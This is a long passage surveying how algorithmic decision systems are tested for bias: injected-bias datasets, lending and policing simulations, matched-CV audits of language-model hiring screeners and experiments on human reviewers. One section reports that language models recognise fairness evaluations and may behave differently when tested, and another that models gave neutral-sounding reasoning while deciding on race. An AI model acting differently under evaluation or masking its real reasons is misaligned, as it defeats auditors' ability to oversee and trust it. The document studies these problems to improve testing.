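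These results probably make the remedy look somewhat worse than it is. The ideal rule in the comparison was estimated from clean data, and the estimate was poor with 300 or 3,000 examples, so some of the disagreement comes from errors in that estimate. The constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one at all three sizes. The noise was also close to the theorem's limit. For a 20% minority, the condition holds at every level of deletion only if η is at most about 0.44. A lender with more predictable borrowers might need fewer examples.

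### Why the remedy fails when base rates differ

More data cannot help if the groups' base rates differ. Suppose the ideal rule would approve 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, with the same noise as before. Out of 100 majority applicants, it approves 80, of whom 48 repay, and rejects 20, of whom 8 would have repaid. It therefore approves 48 of the 56 repayers, or 86%. Out of 100 minority applicants, it approves 30 of the 50 repayers, or 60%. Because the ideal rule violates the constraint, no model that satisfies the constraint can match it.

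Actual repayment rates here differ by only six percentage points, 56% against 50%, but the damage is large. With 30,000 training examples and 40% of the favourable minority examples deleted, the constrained model agreed with the ideal rule on 42.3% of minority cases on average, compared with 50% for simply approving everyone in the minority.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any data distribution and any class of models. The extension still requires the most accurate model to be fair in the first place, so it does not make the remedy work in this case.

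### Different biases need different remedies

Blum and Stangl also compared remedies for a second bias, in which some minority borrowers who repaid their loans are falsely labeled as defaulters. Their results are theoretical and assume equal base rates. The "yes" entries in the table also require the minority to be small enough and the noise low enough.

| Remedy | Favourable minority examples missing | Favourable minority examples mislabelled | Both |
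|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Giving the minority's favourable examples more weight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statistical parity (equal approval rates) | No | No | No |

False labels affect equal opportunity and equalised odds differently. If half of the minority's repayers in the example are wrongly labelled as defaulters, the ideal rule appears to approve 70 of 150 defaulters in the minority, or 47%, against 40% in the majority. This difference violates equalised odds, although it comes entirely from the false labels. Equal opportunity compares only people recorded as repaying. The ideal rule approves 30 of these 50 people in the minority, or 60%, the same rate as in the majority, so it still satisfies equal opportunity.

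Simulations by Akpinar and colleagues fit this pattern. They kept the majority's label noise at 40% and varied the minority's from 0 to 45%. Under equalised odds, agreement in the minority fell as the two rates moved apart. Deleting minority members regardless of their labels also reduced agreement, but mainly at extreme levels. Agreement was above 90% for smaller deletions and fell to 69.4% when 99% of the minority was missing. Missing values in one feature had little effect until that feature was blank for the entire minority, when agreement dropped to 63.5%.

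Bias injection also works on real records if the tester leaves some of them unaltered for the test. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this with five tabular datasets of personal data and two datasets of medical images. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how well the features revealed group membership. One way they varied this was to add a feature consisting of group membership plus random noise. The less noise they added, the more accurately the feature revealed group membership.

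Akpinar and colleagues concluded that researchers overestimate the harm from having few examples of a group, and that biased labels can do far more harm when combined with features that strongly indicate group membership. This makes sense, because a model can learn to treat a group worse only if its inputs reveal who belongs to it. The finding about having few examples is harder to generalise. The study's two groups were designed to need different rules, so the model could learn little about the minority from majority examples. In many real datasets, the same features probably predict the outcome in similar ways for both groups.

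Using real data also makes it less certain that the original labels are correct. One of the seven datasets was COMPAS, whose labels depend on arrests. Its test set contains no injected bias, but any bias from policing remains.

### Invented applicants as test data

Besides testing remedies, simulated people can serve as test cases for a finished model, which is useful when a tester cannot get real records or when the records do not include ethnicity. EU law also gives synthetic data priority over sensitive personal data where the synthetic data is good enough.

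Two papers examine whether bias measured on synthetic people matches bias measured on real people. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) proposes a way to generate test cases that include demographic details a bank lacks, and reports that fairness measures calculated on them closely match those from real data. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) tests synthetic data with added privacy protection for the people in the original records. For every dataset and model, the average difference in fairness measures between the synthetic and real data was below 0.1. A difference that small can still change the result of an audit, since an error of 0.09 would turn a selection ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, into 0.84, which passes.

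Language models can now write entire fictitious applications. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, used such applications to test whether other language models pick the better of two candidates. They collected 186 job advertisements and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write CVs that met each job's requirements. They then added or removed one to three relevant qualifications to create pairs in which the right choice was known, because one candidate had every qualification the other had and at least one more.

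They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs. When the candidates differed by only one qualification, it was right in 87% of the pairs written by Claude and 93% of those written by Gemini. Llama 3.3 70B scored 44% and 50%, mostly because it declined to choose. Scores could depend a good deal on which model wrote the CVs. When the candidates differed by two qualifications, GPT-4o mini scored 74% on Claude's pairs and 90% on Gemini's.

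For other pairs, the researchers kept the qualifications the same and added signs of race and gender. When the models had to choose, most picked white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

Castleman and colleagues also checked their method against anonymised CVs that real people had posted on Reddit. The share of correct answers fell by nine percentage points on average, so synthetic CVs are an easier test. They report that the ranking of the models stayed stable. Their figures broadly support this, except that Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, dropped from second place on synthetic software-engineering CVs to sixth on real ones. An employer relying on the synthetic test alone could have picked it by mistake.

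### Simulating what happens over time

A lender's decisions change who applies later and with what credit history, so a system that treats groups equally at launch may not do so after several years. In 2020 Google released ML-fairness-gym, a toolkit for simulating such feedback. It came with four simulated settings, which *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists as lending, monitoring sites for incidents, college admissions and vaccine allocation. In the lending simulation, a bank sees each applicant's credit score and group and decides whether to lend. Repayment raises the score and default lowers it, so the bank's later applicants come from a changed population.

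*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) compares a bank that maximises profit with one that must also satisfy equal opportunity. The second bank sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group. The extra defaults lowered the group's average credit score, and the gap between the groups became wider than under the profit-maximising bank. But the group also received significantly more loans. Whether its members were better off depends on whether loans or credit scores matter more to them.

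The experiment also showed that equal treatment at every step can add up to unequal treatment overall. Suppose a bank approves 80% of repayers in each group in a good year and 40% in a bad year. If 900 of one group's 1,000 repayers apply in the good year and the rest apply in the bad year, the bank approves 76% of them in total. If only 100 of the other group's 1,000 repayers apply in the good year and the rest apply in the bad year, it approves 44%.

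A developer usually has many settings to choose and doesn't know how people will react. She, Biswas and colleagues present a program for this situation in *FairSense* (2025). The developer gives the program the design options, a measure of fairness, a dataset and a model of how decisions change the population. Where an effect is uncertain, such as how far a default lowers a credit score, the developer enters several possible values.

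The program then simulates each combination of values repeatedly, because chance makes every run different, and stops when the average is precise to within about 5%. For each run, it records how far unfairness rises above its starting level, either on average or at its worst. It then fits a regression to find which choices and assumptions explain the differences between combinations. To save time, it can simulate only a sample of the combinations in which every pair of values occurs at least once. With ten yes-or-no parameters, this takes 12 combinations instead of 1,024.

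They tried it on lending, software that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction, and software that predicts where crimes will occur. The fairness measures differ, so the sizes of the values can't be compared across rows of the table.

| Case | Combinations | Simulated runs | Change in average unfairness | Most influential parameter, with the share of variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
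| Lending | 768 | 6,844 | Rose by 3.2% | Whether the bank maximises profit or satisfies equal opportunity (77%) |
| Opioid risk | 168 | 1,780 | From 0.3% to 2.9% | Type of model (97%) |
| Predictive policing | 105 | 2,304 | From 0.7% to 21.5% | Share of crimes police discover outside the predicted hotspots (69%) |

The feedback is clearest in policing, where the software sends officers to places with many recorded crimes. The officers discover more crimes there, and the software uses these new records to send more officers back. The software would probably have passed a test before launch, because the gap between districts was small at the start. In lending, results varied widely around the average, and unfairness rose by at least 10% in about 17% of the combinations. The profit-maximising bank did better in the long run, as in Google's simulation.

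The percentages in the last column depend on the ranges the researchers tested. They varied the discovery rate from 0.2 to 0.5 outside hotspots, but only from 0.8 to 1.0 inside them. This narrower range partly explains why the rate inside hotspots accounted for only 5% of the variation.

### Does a simulation only return its assumptions?

The main objection to this work is that a simulation's results only reflect its programmer's assumptions. Lending is a good test of this objection because researchers have simulated it with different assumptions. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who respond to the bank's decisions. Each approval temporarily makes a group apply more, and poorer groups apply less to begin with. The simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the men start out wealthier.

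Under equal opportunity, men's wealth grew four times as fast as women's. The bank met the constraint early and kept meeting it, but women gradually stopped applying, so fewer and fewer of them received loans. This matches the earlier finding that equal opportunity can do harm over time. But the profit-maximising bank, which had looked better in the earlier simulations, did about as badly, with a final wealth gap of 1,181 on the simulation's scale, compared with 1,087 under equal opportunity. A bank penalised for the wealth gap itself reduced it to 47 and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

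The simulations also differ in what happens to borrowers who default, which makes even their agreement about equal opportunity less convincing. In Google's simulation, these borrowers lose part of their credit score, which is how generous lending hurt the disadvantaged group. In Eutopia they lose nothing, so lending too much cannot hurt a borrower, and the harm from equal opportunity must have a different cause. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* describes another lending simulation, in which the decisions of a bank with no fairness constraint seem to become fairer, but only because disadvantaged applicants drop out.

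She and her colleagues did not check their simulations against reality, because that would have meant running harmful systems on real people. They found that their results for lending and policing were consistent with earlier mathematical analyses. This is weak support, since those analyses are models too, and the one for lending used the same credit data. Their stronger defense of simulation is that a developer can vary a doubtful assumption and see whether the conclusion changes, but this works only for assumptions someone has thought of. Their lending study varied how much a default lowers a credit score, but had no parameter for whether people stop applying after a refusal.

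Simulations provide stronger evidence against a remedy than for one. If a vendor claims that equalised odds corrects biased training data in general, a single simulated population in which it fails refutes the claim. The failure with unequal base rates is especially strong evidence, because simple arithmetic explains it without any invented behaviour. A success proves much less, since it may depend on a convenient feature of the simulated world.

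Still, a remedy's failure in simulation is evidence against using it in a real system only if the simulated conditions are no harder than the real ones. The poor results with 300 examples came from very noisy data, so they do not rule out the remedy for a small lender with predictable borrowers. Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating their results as proof that a remedy works or fails in practice. The synthetic CVs are a better basis for rejecting a system, because they were easier than real ones for almost every model. If a screening model often fails to choose the synthetic candidate with one more relevant qualification, an employer has good reason not to try it on real applicants.

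## Controlled experiments with matched cases, on models and on the people who use them

Synthetic CVs can show whether a screening model picks the better of two candidates and whether it treats two equally good candidates alike. To test for equal treatment, the tester writes one application, copies it, and changes only a detail that signals group membership, usually the name. The tester then submits each version separately and compares the answers. One pair proves little, because the system may react to a particular name or give slightly random answers. The tester therefore repeats the comparison with many applications and names.

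Economists developed the method to study employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises two influential experiments. In the first, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Candidates with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies, and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. The 50% difference in the earlier study was a gap of only about 3.2 points, because few applicants of either group heard back. In a system that invites half of all applicants, a 3.2-point gap would mean only about 6% more invitations.

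### The arithmetic of a matched-case test

Gao and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They took 6,006 American advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers gave the model one candidate at a time, along with the firm, job title, location and date of the advertisement, and required a yes or no answer on whether to offer a telephone interview.

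Most pairs don't show whether the model favors one candidate, because both get the same answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. Only the White candidate got the interview in 953 pairs, and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in interview rates.

If the names made no systematic difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even division. With b and c for the two counts, the statistic is:

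(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the value is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it cannot plausibly explain the gap.

Bias is harder to detect with fewer pairs. With 24,024 pairs, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.3 points either way. With 500 pairs and the same share of split decisions, it would be about 2.1 points, so a tester could easily miss the bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

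The four pairs for one advertisement resemble each other, so they count for less than four independent pairs. Gao and colleagues corrected for this by recalculating the gap 2,000 times on random samples of whole advertisements. They also tested 14 models, and testing more models makes it more likely that at least one will look biased by chance. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.36% for each model. Two models that had seemed biased, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, did not meet this stricter threshold.

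### An early test with hypothetical decisions

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), published by Anthropic, reports an early test of a language model as a decision-maker. The researchers had a model write hypothetical decision scenarios, each about a paragraph long, on matters such as jobs and credit, and had people check them. They either stated the person's race and gender or implied them with a name and pronouns.

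*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports that the differences in that study favoured women and minorities. The study's researchers removed most of the bias by adding a sentence to the prompt that asked the model not to let race, gender or age influence the decision. The same year, Veldanda and colleagues found that such instructions also worked on real CVs with changed names. An employer who read both studies could reasonably have concluded that a well-worded prompt was enough.

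### Realistic context brings the bias back

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that warning the model against bias stopped working once the prompt looked more like one an employer would write. They began with the scenarios and CVs from the two 2023 studies, but used only the 120 CVs from information technology and dropped nine very long ones. Every prompt told the model to screen candidates and contained one of four warnings against bias, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed framework for fair hiring.

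The researchers then added details to the prompt. One version named the employer and its location and described its culture, using text from the public careers page of a company such as Meta or General Motors. Another told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The model answered yes or no, in some versions after writing out its reasoning.

Without these details, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points in the four open models tested. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When these commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared but returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10%.

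These figures are averages over the four warnings, and the gap for a single combination of model, context and warning could reach 15 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Meta's page includes phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. When Karvonen and Marks deleted all such phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size.

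It is unclear why context has this effect, but the cutoff may be part of the reason. A name can change a decision only if the candidate is close to the cutoff, and an instruction to accept the top 10% changes which candidates are close. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so Karvonen and Marks had to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, because a model that rejects everyone cannot show a gap, however biased it is. It is harder to see why a description of the company's culture would move the cutoff.

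The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race and gender, both by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They looked most closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Even in these cases, the reasoning contained only neutral-sounding justifications. A reviewer checking a sample of the explanations would therefore have found no sign of bias.

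Removing names did not eliminate the bias either. Karvonen and Marks took CVs without names and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. Some CVs listed the network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed the network of Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

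The study used CVs from only one occupational field and compared only Black and White men and women. Most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description, and the models it tested are now at least a generation old. But its results are a strong reason to run matched cases with the exact prompt the employer intends to use, including the company description and any quota, and to repeat the test when either changes.

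### A remedy inside the model

Since warnings in the prompt were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model converts text into and passes through its many layers. They ran the 2023 scenarios through each model and averaged the activations separately for two groups, such as Black and White people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and an activation's position along it indicates which group the text seems to be about.

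They rescaled this direction so that highly variable numbers would not dominate it, and gave it a length of one. Call it u, and let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. When the model later processes a CV, the remedy replaces each activation v with:

v − (v · u − b) u

The term v · u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the average position is 5 for White people and 1 for Black people, so b is 3. If one CV's activation is at 4.6 and another's is at 1.2, both move to 3, and the rest of each activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer.

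The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and never above 2.5. The remedy also reduced the bias linked to colleges, even though the researchers had derived the direction from other material. This supports their view that the models were inferring race from the college, not just reacting to its prestige.

Setting the signal to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by only 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models, but by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder version, which set the signal to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

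This remedy requires access to the model's activations, so the company that runs a commercial model could use it, but an employer who rents the model usually cannot. Even a perfect result on matched cases would not rule out the gaps in error rates described at the start.

### Newer models and conflicting results

The study by Gao and colleagues covers 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The table shows the gaps for five of them, in percentage points.

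| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | None detectable |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None detectable | None detectable |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favoured White names. Of the 13 newer models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other six had small gaps or none. Results were similar with Castleman and colleagues' synthetic CVs, where most models picked White men least often.

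Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected an old bias and later came closer to neutrality. This is possible, but their evidence for the old bias comes from a single model. Anthropic's study had already found differences in favour of minorities in 2023, so a model's release date does not reliably predict the direction of its bias. Claude 3 Haiku also fits the explanation poorly, because it had no detectable race gap but the largest gender gap of all, 5.8 points in favour of women.

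Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no bias in a test of five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 CVs, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, each under 40 different names. The models rated cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four cases by priority. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance between White people and other groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White candidates was 0.2 points, and the margin of error excluded a gap much above half a point.

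A result of "no bias" could also mean that the test was too weak to find any. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted known biases in the rankings of emergency patients, a form of bias injection. The analysis recovered a shift of 0.48 positions when they moved one group by half a position on average, and 0.08, which could have been chance, when they moved it by a tenth. The test would have caught a large bias but might have missed a small one. They collected more rankings for hiring and could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions there, but not for loans or emergency patients.

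Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions in the rankings, about twice the largest demographic effect of changing names, although the difference between the two effects could be chance. A tester who always lists the Black candidate second could mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a related error themselves. When they reworded the instructions for some of the hiring cases, Black candidates seemed to do much worse because the smaller sample had paired Black names with weaker CVs. When they compared names on the same CVs, the gap shrank from 0.32 to 0.01.

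Low precision does not explain the disagreement with Gao and colleagues, because a gap of 1 point across the five models would have been visible. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, which Gao and colleagues found favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Their prompts named a firm and a job, while Vohra and Ravikiran kept theirs minimal. The experiments of Karvonen and Marks make this difference an obvious possible explanation, but neither study tested it. Neither study included a description of company culture or a selective quota, so the newest models' good results come from the easier kind of test.

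The direction of bias can also depend on what the model is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model given identical CVs for men and women was more likely to hire the women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. Testers therefore need to check the salaries a model proposes as well as its yes-or-no decisions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women, and suggests that the wording of the task and of the job advertisement may change the direction of bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises other experiments that found worse advice for people with names linked to women and racial minorities, and hiring emails that favoured White over Hispanic applicants.

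### What else a name reveals

A distinctively Black name may also suggest that its bearer comes from a poorer family. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their test cannot separate race from class. Names can suggest age too, because they go in and out of fashion. Someone who compares Kevin with Mildred is comparing a man with a woman, but probably also a middle-aged person with a very old one. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by giving both candidates in a pair the same stated age.

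Whether the system rejected an applicant because of race or class affects what the tester can conclude, even if it may not matter to the applicant. If the system is reacting to class, a Black applicant whose name doesn't suggest a poor background may face no penalty, while a White applicant from a poor family may face one that the test did not measure. Removing only information about race could then leave the problem in place.

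Testers can reduce the risk by using several names for each group and leaving out one at a time to see whether the result depends on it. They can also compare names that suggest the same race but different classes. Signs other than names have their own complications. A college, for example, also suggests prestige and a region. But if a name and a college give the same result, it is less likely to be caused by something else that either one suggests.

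A name is also a weak signal, and some models may hardly respond to it. Real applications contain many other signals of group identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and another study in which nine open models could infer group identity from the prose of CVs without names. A model that passes a names-only test may still discriminate against real applicants.

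### Models that recognise the test

Matched-case tests assume that a system treats test cases like real ones, which is doubtful for recent language models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often detect when they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

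A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that recognising a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for the model Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

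Vohra and Ravikiran have directly measured whether models recognize bias tests. They showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. When the request involved four candidates who were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models described it in their own words as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, and they picked that answer every time when given a list of purposes to choose from.

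Vohra and Ravikiran also disguised the test by making the four candidates differ in quality as well as race. They balanced the sets so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position, which meant that bias could show up only across many sets. When the models answered in their own words, they called these requests fairness tests only 2% of the time. When they chose from a list of answers, they picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of control sets with no racial contrast, so they evidently chose that answer because it was on the list.

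Measurements of recognition are similarly unreliable in other fields. Li and colleagues found that a question chosen because it detects recognition well in one model can do little better than chance on another.

Researchers do not yet know whether a model's results change when it recognises a bias test. In Vohra and Ravikiran's obvious tests, the models always ranked the four candidates as equal. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they called those sets fairness tests as often as the obvious ones. The models may have been cautious because they recognised a test, or they may have ranked the candidates as equal because they were equally good. A study by Lukk, which Vohra and Ravikiran set out to extend, provides some evidence for caution. In decisions about charitable aid, the differences between groups were several times larger when Lukk disguised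 the test.

Experiments on other behaviour give mixed results on whether announcing an evaluation changes what a model does. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how a model's own values influence answers that should not depend on them. This bias fell greatly when the researchers stated in the prompt that it was part of an evaluation. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond to warnings and restrictions. Announcing an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling the agents what it was testing changed the results substantially.

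If bias tests work the same way, a prompt that gives away its purpose is a bigger problem than one that only looks artificial. Four identical CVs under four names make the purpose obvious, while showing one CV at a time hides the comparison. Recognizing the test might also explain part of what Karvonen and Marks found, since a prompt full of details about Meta looks less like a fairness test, but they did not measure this. A tester could run the same cases with and without a sentence announcing a fairness test, and compare the gaps between groups.

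### How people respond to biased advice

Many organisations rely on their staff to catch a model's mistakes, and a tester can also check whether they do. The experiment with 1,411 professionals mentioned earlier tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. The applicants added up sets of numbers for five minutes, which measured how productive they would be as employees. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

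The researchers then trained models to predict who would be in the top 30%. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality and were less accurate, at 85% compared with 91% or 92%.

Each professional acted as an employer or a lender and chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done. The applicants in a pair could differ in several ways, so these were not matched cases. The researchers used regression to separate the effects of gender and nationality from those of the other differences.

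Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. People who received the generic advice discriminated against women and Italians. The fair advice removed the preference for women, according to the paper, or reduced it, according to the EU Policy Lab's more cautious summary. The fair advice did not reduce bias by nationality.

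People followed both kinds of model equally readily, even though the researchers had told them that the generic one took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A warning label on a biased system may therefore do little to stop people from following it.

People did not follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, by two points, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the advice. This weak influence was still enough to turn a preference for women into one for men, which suggests that a system's bias can reach the final decisions even when staff don't defer to it.

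The advice also did not suppress people's own preferences. The kinds of applicants that participants had said they favoured before the choices began affected their decisions equally in all three conditions. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer rules on when to override the model, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

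In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington studied people who screened CVs with biased recommendations from language models. They conclude that such recommendations alter people's hiring decisions and limit their autonomy. This agrees with the European experiment that a person in the process does not reliably filter out the model's bias.

### Bringing reviewers into the sandbox

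In the European experiment, sandbox testing without reviewers would have given misleading results for both kinds of model. It would have shown that the generic models strongly favoured men, but not that staff would follow them only loosely. For the fair models, it would have shown no effect of nationality, even though the final decisions favoured Germans. A silent run also leaves out how staff respond to the model.

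Before any live pilot, an organisation can test how its own staff use the system's advice by giving them fictitious applications to decide. It can randomly assign each reviewer to work without advice, with the system's real advice, or with advice to which the tester has added a known bias. The last group's decisions show how much a bias in the model would affect outcomes if earlier tests had missed it. Different reviewers should get different copies of a matched case, because someone who sees both will notice that they match.

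Such a test is still artificial. The professionals in the European experiment earned about five euros and saw six facts about each applicant, whereas a recruiter may have a whole CV, a deadline and a manager's expectations. Reviewers can also recognise a test and may be more careful than usual. Mixing the fictitious files into an ordinary day's work would help, provided someone removes them before they lead to a real interview.

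Small organisations will also struggle to get precise results. The European experiment had more than 5,500 choices in each condition, enough to detect a difference of about 2 percentage points between two conditions. If an employer gave 20 recruiters the real advice and another 20 the biased advice, and each recruiter judged 12 pairs, it would have 240 choices per condition. It could then detect only differences of about 9 points or more. If each recruiter judged 60 pairs, it could detect a difference of about 4 points. These estimates are optimistic because they treat every choice as independent, and one recruiter's choices tend to resemble each other.

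## Tests on real cases without effect: past records and silent runs

An employer with 40 recruiters can collect at most a few thousand judgements on fictitious applications, whereas a lender using replay can run a new model on a hundred thousand old applications in an afternoon. The old applications come from real people, so they include the differences in income, schooling and work history that matched cases leave out.

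Replay lets a tester compare two versions of a system on the same people. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* does this with a model that predicts whether doctors will admit an emergency patient. One version had the patient's race among its inputs and the other did not. Both versions predicted correctly for 76.75% of patients. But the version without race identified 65% of the White patients whom doctors admitted and 54% of the Black patients, while the version with race identified 65% and 43%, doubling the gap from 11 points to 22. The version with race flagged fewer Black patients, so it missed more admissions but also raised fewer false alarms, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

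It is harder to tell whether the model was unfair to the Black patients it missed. Its label is the doctors' decision, so if doctors sent home some Black patients they should have admitted, the records count those decisions as correct.

Results on past records also depend on the measure. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a review, describes a study by Lucas and colleagues of four models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of bowel cancer surgery. On records of 112,077 patients, all four models had statistically significant differences in error rates between racial groups, but they also passed the four-fifths rule for Black compared with White patients. With that many records, even a small difference can be significant, and the four-fifths rule doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. Neither result is enough to decide whether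 a hospital should use any of these models.

### How American lenders test a model

US lenders have probably tested algorithms for bias longer than anyone else. The United States has banned discrimination in credit since 1974, and lenders have used statistical scoring for most of the time since. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people who do or supervise this testing, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations. None came from a small lender or a state regulator. People whose job is to prevent discrimination may also describe their work too favourably, although many interviewees were blunt about its failings.

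American law prohibits disparate treatment, which means deciding on the basis of race, sex or another protected characteristic. It also prohibits disparate impact, which means using a practice that disadvantages a group without a sufficient business reason, even if nobody intended it. Lenders test for each separately.

A lender first sorts its models by risk. A model that decides who gets a loan, or at what interest rate, gets the deepest test, and one further from the customer gets a lighter test. Reviewers then check the inputs for protected characteristics, ask whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and calculate how closely it correlates with a protected characteristic. A former regulator described lists that sort variables into green (acceptable), yellow (needs more analysis) and red (may not go into a model).

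For the riskiest models, the lender also compares results between groups. Many lenders use the selection ratio, which they call the adverse impact ratio. Another common measure is the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the averages are 700 and 670 and the standard deviation is 60, the result is 0.5. Regulators have not set exact methods or thresholds, so a gap that leads to more work at one bank may pass at another.

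One lawyer's institution compares the model's predictions with past default rates instead. If 6% of White borrowers and 10% of Black borrowers defaulted, and the model predicts similar rates, the institution considers the model low-risk. This test has the same weakness as checking the hospital algorithm's predictions against costs. If the lender used to charge Black borrowers more interest, the higher payments may have caused some of the defaults, and a model that predicts those defaults accurately will still pass. Another lawyer's bank often skips statistical testing when a model uses only ordinary credit data, partly because staff are not sure what they would change.

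### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Outside mortgages, American lenders generally do not have applicants' self-reported race. They can ask for it, but the law requires lenders that collect this data to test for discrimination, which may deter some. Many instead estimate race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, endorsed in a white paper.

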